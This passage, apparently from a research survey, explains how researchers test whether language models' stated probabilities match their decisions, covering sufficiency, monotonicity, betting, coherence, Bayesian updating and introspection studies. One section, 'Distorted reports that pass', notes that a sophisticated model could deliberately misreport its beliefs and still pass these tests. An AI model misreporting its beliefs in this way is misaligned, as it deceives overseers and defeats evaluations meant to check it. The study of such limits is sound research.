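| 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Deferral rises and then falls, although nothing about this pattern seems unreasonable. Yamin and colleagues therefore combine the actions into one index:

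index at report p = sum over all actions a of q(a) × d(a)

Here d(a) is the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. If d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for clearing, the index rises from 0.125 to 0.40 to 0.70, and the model passes.

The reason the index cannot fall is short enough to give in full. Let q be the agent's choice probabilities when the expected utilities are V, and let q′ be its choice probabilities when they are V′. A dot means multiplying action by action and adding up. Since each pattern of choices is the best one in its own situation:

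- q·V − C(q) ≥ q′·V − C(q′)
- q′·V′ − C(q′) ≥ q·V′ − C(q)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves (q′ − q)·(V′ − V) ≥ 0. When the patient is either ill or healthy, raising the belief from p to p′ changes each action's expected utility by (p′ − p) × d(a), so the index must be at least as high at p′ as at p.

A researcher does not know the values of d, so the test searches for any values between 0 and 1 that make the index rise from each group of reports to the next. The margin is the smallest of these rises under the most favourable values. In the example, the best value for deferral is about 0.56, and the margin is 0.29. If the margin is negative, no preferences of the permitted kind could explain the choices.

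### What the two conditions establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions exactly when some perturbed utility maximiser could hold the stated probabilities as its true beliefs and produce the same reports, decisions and outcomes. The preceding arguments show that such an agent must meet the conditions. For the converse, they construct an agent that believes the model's reports and takes each action as often as the model did at that report. Monotonicity guarantees that some utilities and some cost make those frequencies optimal, although the cost may be convex without being strictly convex. Sufficiency guarantees that an agent choosing from the report alone will be right and wrong about patients as often as the model was.

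The theorem also shows that a researcher who has only reports, decisions and outcomes from one task, and who assumes nothing more about the model's preferences, has no further condition to check. To learn more, the researcher has to state the payoffs, compare several tasks, examine the model's internals or change its beliefs.

Like Savage's theorem, this result is about how an agent can be modeled. The stated probabilities can serve as beliefs in a model that reproduces the decisions, and an as-if theorist can accept this without supposing that the probabilities caused anything.

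### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from an American telephone survey. A paediatric specialist built the probability models behind the other two. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The AI models gave a probability of the condition in one conversation and made a decision in another. For the decision, each model reported whether it felt able to decide and what it would choose if it had to. The researchers converted these answers into diagnosing, clearing or deferring. The prompts mentioned no costs.

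Sufficiency failed in all 16 pairs of model setting and task (four of each), according to a statistic that measures how much information the decision adds about the illness once the report is known. To see how large the failures were, the researchers trained one program to predict illness from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision. They kept each patient's five repetitions together so that neither program was tested on a patient in its training data.

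| Model setting | Average cut in squared error from adding the decision | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

All these cuts in error are well below the 29 percent in the invented example. Adding the decision helped most with heart disease, where it cut the error by about 16 percent on average and by 10 percent even for GPT-5 at high reasoning. For diabetes it made almost no difference except with Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairs, so an observer would struggle to use the information behind some of the rejections, even though they are statistically firm.

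Choices mostly moved in the right direction. The monotonicity margin was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 pairs and could not be distinguished from zero in 6. In the remaining pair, Llama on the fever task, it was small but clearly negative (−0.011). Llama also had the largest margin, 0.27 on the crying task, where its decisions revealed more information missing from its reports than in any other pair. A report can therefore strongly guide a model's decisions and still leave out much of what the model used.

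### Missing information or a noisy report

Sufficiency can fail even when a model conceals nothing. Suppose a model correctly believes that some patients have a 20 percent risk of illness and others a 40 percent risk, and diagnoses only the second group. Its reports vary at random, so that 50 patients from each group receive a report of 30 percent. Of these, 20 of the 50 it diagnoses will be ill, as will 10 of the 50 it clears. The decision gives more information about a patient's risk than the report does, but only because the report is an imprecise reading of the belief behind both.

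Yamin and colleagues did find noise of this kind. When they repeated a question, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. But noise does not explain the worst result, which came from Llama on the diabetes task. Llama's reports there varied by only about 4 points, yet adding its decision cut the prediction error by between 21 and 39 percent. Its decisions on that task seem to have used information that its reports consistently omitted.

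Averaging several answers reduces the noise, and a later study of newer models takes this approach further. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From 16 answers and decisions about each case, they estimated a single latent belief, an unobserved number meant to account for all of them. They then measured how much learning one decision would change an observer's estimate of the outcome. The most capable models scored below 5 percent on average, on a scale where the invented example with 100 patients would score 40 percent.

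This result is encouraging but does not overturn the earlier rejections. Smolin and Wilder tested the inferred number, not the stated probability alone. They also inferred that number partly from the decision under test, which makes it easier for the number to capture everything the decision reveals. The finding suggests that a single decision by a capable model contains little information about the outcome that is missing from the model's other answers. A developer who asks for one probability will still get a noisier summary than the inferred number.

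### Betting against a stated belief

Instead of leaving a model's preferences open, researchers can tell it what they should be. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (also cited as *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. They first measured each model's confidence, both by asking for a number and by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answers "true" and "false". In the betting task, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

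For the logarithm, the best bet on "yes" has a simple formula, where p is the model's probability and m is the market's:

share of capital to bet = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Under this goal, if the market's probability is 45.4 percent and the model's estimate is 55.4 percent, the best bet is 0.1/0.546 of a $100 budget, or about $18.30. Most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

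The direction of a bet is more telling than its size, because choosing the size takes arithmetic. Anyone who wants more money and has to bet should back "yes" when their probability is above the market's and "no" when it is below. No model did this more than 79 percent of the time under any combination of goal and measure of confidence. By the formula used earlier for people, which allows for lucky guesses, this means that at most 58 percent of bets followed the stated belief. That is within the range of the human experiments, but the GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time.

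Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain why the models' bets conflict with their reports. When Pal and colleagues had the models bet on a fair coin at unfair odds, all but one chose the right side every time. The models' bets were also stable, with a correlation of around 85 to 90 percent between the sides a model chose under the two goals. Stable bets that conflict with the reports are what one would expect if a model used a different probability for betting, or no probability at all.

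The design allows other explanations, though. The models stated their confidence before seeing the market price, but saw the price before they bet. A model that stated 70 percent may sensibly lower its estimate to 50 after seeing a market price of 45. It should still bet on "yes", but its estimate is now so close to the price that ordinary fluctuation could lead it to bet on "no". This could lower the rate of matching bets towards one half, though not below it. The sample prompt in the paper also contains only one worked example, a bet on "yes", which may have led some models to bet on "yes" whatever they believed. The prompt for the coin toss gave an example of each bet.

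Smolin and Wilder used bets without a market price. They presented equivalent decisions in three ways. For example, they told a model to screen a patient if the risk of illness was at least a third. In the other two versions, they told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. In all three, the model should act when the probability of illness is above one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when acting meant placing a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions came close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. The inconsistency that Pal and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the older models and partly from the prompts they used, but separating the two would require running the original test on newer models.

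### When the stakes change

When payoffs are stated, researchers can distinguish two errors. A model may make a decision that doesn't follow from the payoffs and the probability it reports, or it may report a different probability once it sees the payoffs. The second is an error because the payoffs are not evidence about what will happen.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models that can run on local hardware. In one case, a model decides whether to give a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 percent. The researchers asked for the probability in one conversation without payoffs, and for a probability and a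 decision in another with payoffs. Across 20 datasets, the models both acted against their stated beliefs and changed those beliefs when payoffs appeared.

The researchers then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action it called for. Both errors fell, and much of the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings not included in the training. Unlike training on an accuracy score, this method ties the model's decisions to its reports, at least where the payoffs are explicit. It does not correct the probability, because the target is the model's own earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong.

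Declining to answer is a decision, and how confident a model should be before answering depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing. A model that is 70 percent confident should decline, because answering would earn 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points on average. It should answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models mostly keep answering when the penalty is high, even when they should decline. They would lose much less if their answers were withheld according to a simple rule based on their own stated confidence.

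In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding above if confidence affects which answers a model withholds but the penalty barely affects how many it withholds. Such a model would satisfy monotonicity and still lose many points.

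Pal and colleagues found a similar ordering when they challenged models' answers, for instance by calling them incorrect. Models were generally more likely to stand by answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always defended its more confident answers more often, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. GPT-4o did well here but badly at betting, so agreement between reports and behaviour in one task is weak evidence of agreement in another.

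### Accurate reports that do not explain decisions

Calibration compares a model's reports with outcomes, whereas these tests compare them with its decisions, so a model can do well on one but not the other. In the example of the 100 patients above, the model's report was perfectly calibrated but didn't account for its decisions. The reverse can happen when a model acts on a mistaken belief. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its probability of completing tasks, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. If such a model takes on too many tasks because of the probability it reports, the report is wrong but explains its behaviour well.

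Yamin and colleagues checked whether poor calibration could explain the failures of sufficiency. They replaced each report with a corrected number that matched how often patients with such reports were ill, without reversing the order of any two reports. Sufficiency still failed in all 16 pairs, and the estimated violation grew in 15 of them. This kind of correction cannot separate patients who received the same report. It can also merge groups that the original reports kept apart, which may be why the violations grew.

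Pal and colleagues report that models with better-calibrated confidence sometimes place bets that are less consistent with that confidence. The correlation between calibration and consistency was −0.46 for one measure of confidence and one goal, but it was positive when they asked for confidence as a number. With only seven models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, so they don't help predict whether a well-calibrated model will act on its reports.

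### Distorted reports that pass

Yamin and colleagues treat a pass on their tests more as a failure to disprove the model's report than as proof that the model holds the belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

Even simple misreporting can satisfy both sufficiency and monotonicity. Suppose a model acts on risks of 20, 40 and 60 percent but always reports half of each, giving 10, 20 and 30 percent. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so it contains the same information and sufficiency holds. Higher reports still go with more diagnoses, so monotonicity holds too. Both conditions hold under any distortion that gives different beliefs different numbers and keeps them in order.

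The distortion matters when a researcher uses the reported risks to infer the model's preferences. Suppose the model diagnoses whenever it believes the risk is above 50 percent, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If it reports a risk of 25 percent when it believes the risk is 50 percent, a researcher who accepts the reports will conclude that the model treats a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm.

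Comparing the reports with outcomes would show that the reported risks are too low. But a model that sincerely underestimated every risk by half and actually treated missed cases as three times as bad would produce exactly the same record.

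## Whether an AI system has one stable belief to report

A model that halves every risk it reports at least has a settled number behind each report. A real language model may not, because its answers about a single patient can vary in several ways:

- **Across samples.** The same prompt can produce 25 percent once and 35 percent the next time.
- **Across wordings.** The model may state a 30 percent risk of illness but turn down a bet that would be worth taking at 30 percent.
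- **Across related questions.** It may give illness a 30 percent chance and good health an 80 percent chance, although the two have to add up to 100.
- **Across reasoning.** Two instances may read the same description, write out different arguments about it and reach different conclusions.

Variation across samples is the easiest to handle, because a researcher can ask many times and average the answers. Averaging helps less with the other kinds of variation. If one wording produces an answer of 30 percent and another produces 70, the average of 50 may not describe what the model does under either wording.

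### What it would take to have a belief

Interpretationism is one account of when a system has beliefs. In the version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. As-if theorists in economics also judge such assumptions by how well they predict, but they take successful prediction as a reason not to ask whether the belief is real. Interpretationists think that having a belief just is being predictable in this way.

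Sceptics object that the word "belief" misdescribes what a language model does. Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), stresses that a model computes which words are likely to come next, which is not the same as believing those words. Yamin and colleagues worry that an answer might be just more text. Researchers can test this, because if a model's answers were unconnected, one answer would not help predict another. Shanahan's objection is harder to test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that a model believes anything.

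Some researchers avoid the dispute by defining belief narrowly. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models defer to users, uses "belief" to mean only the probability a model gives when asked, and assumes nothing about the model's internal state. This definition is safe, but it implies that a model that gives different answers to two wordings of the same question has two beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

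In their latent-belief study, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers about a case are consistent with each other. Three of the 16 prompts for each case asked for a probability judgment, one as a number, one as a choice among five ranges, and one as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease or vote a player out of a game.

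The researchers assumed that each case has one latent belief, z, between 0 and 1, and that it affects each decision through a logit equation:

log odds of acting on prompt j = a(j) + b(j) × log odds of z

- a(j) sets how readily the model acts when it receives prompt j.
- b(j) sets how closely its decisions follow the belief. It must be positive, so that a higher belief never makes the model less likely to act.

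With a = 2.77 and b = 2, for example, the model acts 16 percent of the time when z is 10 percent, half the time when z is 20 percent, and 88 percent of the time when z is 40 percent. The curves must be simple and rising because, if the equations could take any form, a single number could encode any set of answers, and a good fit would not be evidence of one stable belief.

The researchers set the scale of the latent belief, z, by assuming that a model's numerical reports equal z on average. If a model halved every risk it reported, the estimate of z would be halved too, so the method would not detect the understatement.

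After fitting the equations, Smolin and Wilder tested them on cases they had set aside. They inferred z from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs the predictions put in the right order. If a model screens 40 patients out of 100, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one screened and one unscreened patient. A concordance of 0.9 means the predicted chance of screening was higher for the screened patient in 2,160 of those pairs. Guessing would give 0.5.

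The most capable of the nine models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number for each case, or using more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured above the level of guessing. For instance, if guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, all the other answers together give 0.90, and the stated probability alone gives 0.86, the share is 0.36/0.40, or 90 percent. A developer who can ask only one question therefore loses little by asking for a probability, at least with a capable model. With weaker models, the probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

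These results are strong evidence that a capable model's answers are connected, but they show less about what connects them. Every prompt about a patient contained the same description, so one number would predict all 16 answers even if the model worked out each one afresh from the patient's age and blood pressure. Only the description and the model's weights could link the answers, because each came from a separate conversation. The study measured a tendency to reach similar conclusions from the same text. An interpretationist can call that tendency a belief. Someone who accepts the causal reading would also want to know whether a single internal state produces the answers.

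### Contradictory decisions from a single belief

A model can contradict itself across wordings and still have one latent belief. For example, a model might have a latent belief that a patient has a 30 percent chance of being ill. When the prompt says to screen anyone with a risk of at least 20 percent, the model screens the patient. An equivalent prompt offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, which is also worth taking above 20 percent. But this model accepts such bets only above 40 percent, so it declines. The two decisions conflict, yet an observer who knew both thresholds could have predicted them from the same 30 percent belief.

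Because of framing effects like this one, Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. They leave open whether requiring a higher probability for bets is an error, since an agent that dislikes risk would do the same.

Giving a model a separate threshold for every wording makes its behaviour easier to fit, so the researchers also ran a stricter test. They fitted their equations to two of the three types of prompt (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted decisions on the third, using only the threshold that the instructions implied. They also fitted the equations to two subject areas and predicted decisions in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, explaining roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variance, but became much worse for weaker models. An observer can still predict a weaker model's decisions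 from its latent belief, but must first learn how the model responds to each wording.

### Instances that have reasoned differently

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and because chance affects the wording, two instances given the same prompt can reach different conclusions. To measure this effect, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely an event was, without requesting a number. They collected five reasoning texts for each of 30 cases in each subject area. They then made five copies of each text and requested a probability after each copy.

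The measure they used is the intraclass correlation:

share due to reasoning = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

If the average answers after five reasoning texts are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent, the variance between texts is 50. If the answers after each text also have a standard deviation of about 7 points, the variance within texts is about 50, so differences between texts account for about half of the total variance.

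The actual shares were typically around one half. They are shares only of the variation among answers about the same case, and they do not show how large that variation is. If every answer about a patient fell between 28 and 32 percent, it would hardly matter where the differences came from. The other half also includes more than noise in reporting, because the probability question, too, told the model to reason before giving its number.

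In a second experiment, the researchers made copies of each reasoning text and asked all 16 prompts after it. They then predicted the decisions from the probability judgments, and the judgments from the decisions, using answers that followed either the same text or a different text about the same case. Answers that followed a different text still predicted better than chance, but answers that followed the same text were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin. The reasoning therefore changed the model's decisions along with its stated probabilities, so the differences in the reports were not only noise. The researchers did not repeat this with their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose instances may agree more closely.

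Something similar may happen in people. In Wolff and Folli's model, people draw a new belief each time they need one. But nobody can return a person to the moment between thinking about a question and answering it.

Branching also creates a problem for tests that collect a model's report and its decision in separate conversations, because the two come from different instances. If the second instance notices a symptom that the first overlooked, its decision will contain information missing from the report, and the model will fail the sufficiency test even though each instance acted on the belief it would have stated. A researcher can avoid this by letting one instance reason, copying the text, and asking one copy for a probability and another for a decision, so that both start from the same reasoning without seeing each other's answers.

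### Whose belief it is

Philosophers including David Chalmers, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin have discussed what would hold a language model's beliefs. It could be the weights, which all copies of a model share, or the instance, which includes the text in the context window. It could also be a persona, a character that a model adopts, such as a cautious doctor. Many instances may share the same persona.

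The branching experiment gives some support to attributing beliefs to the weights and some to attributing them to the instance, since instances with the same weights had similar beliefs but reasoning changed them. Which matters depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to explain why a medical agent cleared a patient needs the belief of the instance that made the decision. A hospital considering the agent needs to know the beliefs of all the instances it is likely to run, and how much they disagree.

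A researcher could use Smolin and Wilder's method to test personas, which they did not do, by giving a model several personas, collecting several reasoning texts under each, and checking whether the stated probabilities cluster by persona. It would also be important to collect decisions at several thresholds, because an instruction to be cautious might raise the stated risk of illness, or it might leave that risk unchanged and make the model order tests at a lower one.

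### Related questions that do not add up

A researcher can use the laws of probability to check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent, even without knowing which answers are correct. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, did this with 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent.

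They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They measured Qwen's probabilities both by reading the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word and by asking it to write the probability as a number.

| System | Average gap between the sum and 100, in points | Pairs with both answers below 50 percent | Pairs with both answers above 50 percent |
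|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, next word | 29.3 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
| Qwen, written number | 12.2 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

The gaps are too large to be explained by chance, because Jev's answers varied so little on repetition that noise alone would have produced a gap of about 1.3 points. When asked about each of the three labels separately, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 114 percent on average, while Qwen's next-word probabilities added up to 71 percent.

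One of the labels meant that the second of two sentences follows from the first. Qwen's next-word probabilities averaged 11 percent for this label and 42 percent for its negation. If bets that pay a dollar when correct were priced at these probabilities, de Finetti's bookmaker could buy one on each for a total of 53 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar.

Each pair of Qwen's answers should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 74 percent when measured by next word and 105 percent when measured by written number. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of measurement. Some of it may also come from sensitivity to wording. When the researchers described the same event as "not this label" and as "one of the other two labels", Jev's answers differed by 6 points on average, about as much as its gap on the negation test.

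Yamin and colleagues checked another law, which says that a probability must equal the average of the probabilities one would give after learning a further fact. If half of all patients are over 60, and a model gives a 50 percent risk to a patient over 60 and 20 percent to a younger one, it should give 35 percent when the age is missing:

P(ill) = P(over 60) × P(ill if over 60) + P(60 or under) × P(ill if 60 or under)

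The researchers asked the language models for all the quantities in the equation and calculated the mismatch as a share of the stated risk. For comparison, they trained a statistical program on the true probabilities and measured its mismatch the same way. The language models' answers were typically much less consistent than the program's, and no model was consistently the best.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from separate conversations frequently break the rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. That coherence is encouraging for anyone who needs a usable set of probabilities, but it is weak evidence of a stable belief. A model that has already written "30 percent ill" can read that answer and subtract to get "70 percent healthy." If it had started with 45 percent, its later answers could have been just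 as coherent.

### Beliefs after new evidence

The same laws govern how a belief should change. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a model's stated risk of illness is 20 percent, and its stated probability of a positive test is nine times as high for an ill patient as for a healthy one. After a positive test, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, so the stated risk should rise to 69 percent.

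Evidence on whether models update this way is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had received only the initial training on text, and found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment first run on people and compared models' final probabilities with those implied by their own earlier answers. The deviations were statistically significant, but the models were accurate overall. In a related experiment in that paper, 75 percent of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89 percent of Claude's were 95 percent or higher, which leaves little room for errors to show.

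Departing from Bayes' theorem can even improve a model's answers. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to take account of evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but departures from the theorem often led to better performance on the task. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a model treats the positive test as nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is really only three times as likely. The correct risk is then 43 percent. Applying the theorem to the model's figure gives 69 percent, so an answer of 45 percent would be incoherent but nearly right.

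A model's earlier answers in a conversation can also act as evidence, though they contain no new information. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60 percent chance and answer B 40 percent. If its probability for A rises to 70 percent after it writes A and falls to 45 percent after it writes B, the average afterwards is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60 percent, the same as before. If the two numbers were 80 and 50, the average would be 68 percent, so answering would tend to make the model more confident in A. Mathematicians call the absence of such drift the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and found drift in the early answers. Repeating a question in one conversation therefore does not give a researcher independent measurements of one belief.

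### Reports against decisions at nine thresholds

A researcher can also infer a belief from decisions and compare it with the stated belief. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked about a new case. One prompt asked for a probability. Nine others asked for a decision, each with stakes that made acting worthwhile above a different probability, from 10 percent to 90 percent in steps of 10.

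A model that acts at the thresholds up to 40 percent and at none of the higher ones reveals a belief between 40 and 50 percent. A model that acts at 30 percent, refuses at 40 and acts again at 50 reveals no single belief. The table gives the share of cases in which the decisions pointed to just one:

| Model setting | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
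| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 100% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 45% |

For the first three settings, the revealed beliefs were also close to the stated ones. Llama's and Qwen's revealed beliefs matched their stated beliefs less closely, even though the comparison left out the cases in which their decisions were least consistent.

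Some of the disagreement comes from trouble weighing the possible losses. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.5 the probability, it reliably chose the better action with medium reasoning, but only 87 to 90 percent of the time without reasoning. An observer who inferred its belief from those decisions would have mistaken errors in applying the belief for errors in the belief itself.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in ways that could have improved both its reports and its decisions. On a task about hail warnings, they rewarded one copy only for accurate probabilities. The loss it would have incurred by acting on its reports fell by 12.5 percentage points (as a share of the largest possible loss), but the loss from the decisions it made in separate conversations fell by only 2.4 points. They rewarded a second copy only for good decisions. Its actual loss fell by 18.4 points,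 but the loss implied by its reports fell by only 2.0 points.

If the reports and the decisions both came from one belief, and training had corrected that belief, both should have improved. Training may instead have taught each copy a better way to produce one kind of answer. When the first copy could see its own stated probability while deciding, its actual loss fell by 11.1 points, so it could use the better number when shown it. The model is far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may share more between reporting and deciding.

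### Consistent decisions from incoherent probabilities

A model can pass the tests of sufficiency and monotonicity and still fail the tests of coherence. The model discussed earlier reports a risk of 50 percent for a patient over 60 and 20 percent for a younger one. If it reports 30 percent when the age is missing, it is incoherent, because the laws of probability require 35. But its decisions can still match its reports. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, diagnosis is worthwhile above a risk of one third. If the model diagnoses the older patient and clears the other two, each decision follows from the number it states for that description.

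The decision tests compare each report with the action the model takes when given the same description, whereas the coherence tests compare reports with one another. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent can pass the decision tests even if the numbers it reports don't form a valid probability distribution. In their experiments, models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the coherence test.

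This limits what a researcher can calculate from a model's answers. A researcher who asked only about the two age groups would calculate a risk of 35 percent for a patient of unknown age and predict that the model will diagnose the disease. But the model states 30 percent for that patient and clears them. If a model is incoherent, it is therefore safer to ask about the exact situation in which it will decide than to calculate the probability from its answers about other situations.

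Coherent reports, like accurate ones, can also come from a model that decides by a rule that ignores them.

### Putting the belief into a choice model

Because a model's belief about a case can differ between instances and wordings, an analyst should enter it in a choice model as a distribution, and say which model, prompt and context it belongs to:

Pr(action) = sum over beliefs b of Pr(b given model, prompt and context) × Pr(action given b)

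An average belief is a poor substitute for a single stable one. Suppose half of a model's instances put a patient's risk at 10 percent and the other half put it at 50 percent. Every instance treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, so it screens when it puts the risk above 20 percent. An analyst using the average belief of 30 percent would predict that the model always screens the patient, when it actually does so half the time. The average would also mislead an analyst inferring the model's preferences. A model that screens half the time at 30 percent appears to be indifferent there, which would imply that it considers a missed case only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

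The distribution should include differences in belief but not noise in reporting, and branching helps to separate the two. Suppose answers about a patient's risk average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the variance comes from the reasoning text while the rest is noise. The instances' beliefs then have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If they follow a bell curve, about 8 percent of instances will believe the risk is below 20 percent and decline to screen. An analyst who treated every answer as a belief would predict 16 percent.

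The prompt used to measure the belief should match the one that will be used in practice, including any persona and the amount of reasoning it allows. Where the wordings have to differ, the analyst can estimate a separate threshold for each, as Smolin and Wilder did. The analyst should also report how the probability was obtained, since Qwen's next-word and written probabilities would have implied different beliefs about the same text. When a new version of the model is released, the analyst has to measure the distribution again, because the old one describes weights that are no longer in use.

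## Whether an AI system can report what drives its decisions

Even careful measurement of a model's stated probabilities does not show whether the model used them to decide. A researcher might find out by asking the model what risk it acted on when it cleared a patient, or how bad it considered a missed case to be, instead of asking how likely the patient is to be ill.

A model can state a patient's risk of illness by considering only the patient, but to explain why it cleared the patient, it needs information about itself. Philosophers use the term "introspection" for the ability to get such information from the inside. A model might judge patients well but explain its own decisions badly. Accurate explanations would largely solve the identification problem, because the model could then report its preferences as well as its beliefs.

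The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the rightmost pair, but said they chose it for its quality. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour largely with general theories about why anyone would act that way. Language models learn from a lot of writing in which people explain themselves, so they could likewise easily produce plausible explanations without any access to their own workings.

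### A causal link or privileged access

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest standard under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the description. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do, and they attributed the whole account to imitation of human writers.

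They were more willing to accept a model's guesses about its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each piece of text. A high temperature makes the text more eccentric, so a model can infer a high temperature from eccentric text it has just written. A correct answer meets their definition because the temperature influenced the text and the text influenced the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report doesn't count as introspection just because it is accurate and caused by the state it describes. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but a bystander could learn the same thing from the thermometer. They argue that introspection should require privileged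 access, meaning that the system gets information about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

To test for this, the researchers had four GPT and Gemini models write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at different temperatures and guess whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They then compared each model's guesses about itself with guesses by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The models were no better at guessing their own temperature than at guessing another model's, and overall they did no better than chance.

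This test is fair for the claim about temperature but weak for introspection in general. Temperature is applied only at the last step, after the network has computed how likely each continuation is, so the network has no direct access to the setting. If a model has an estimate of the probability of illness, the network itself must compute it, so the model might have better access to it.

Which of the two definitions to use also depends on what the researcher needs. For a choice model, the important thing is that the same state produced both the decision and the report. If an outsider could have worked out the same number from the patient's description, the report can still be correct, but asking for it only saves effort. Privileged access matters most when an outsider has no good way to check the report, which is also when a developer would most like to rely on it.

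### Reporting preferences learned in training

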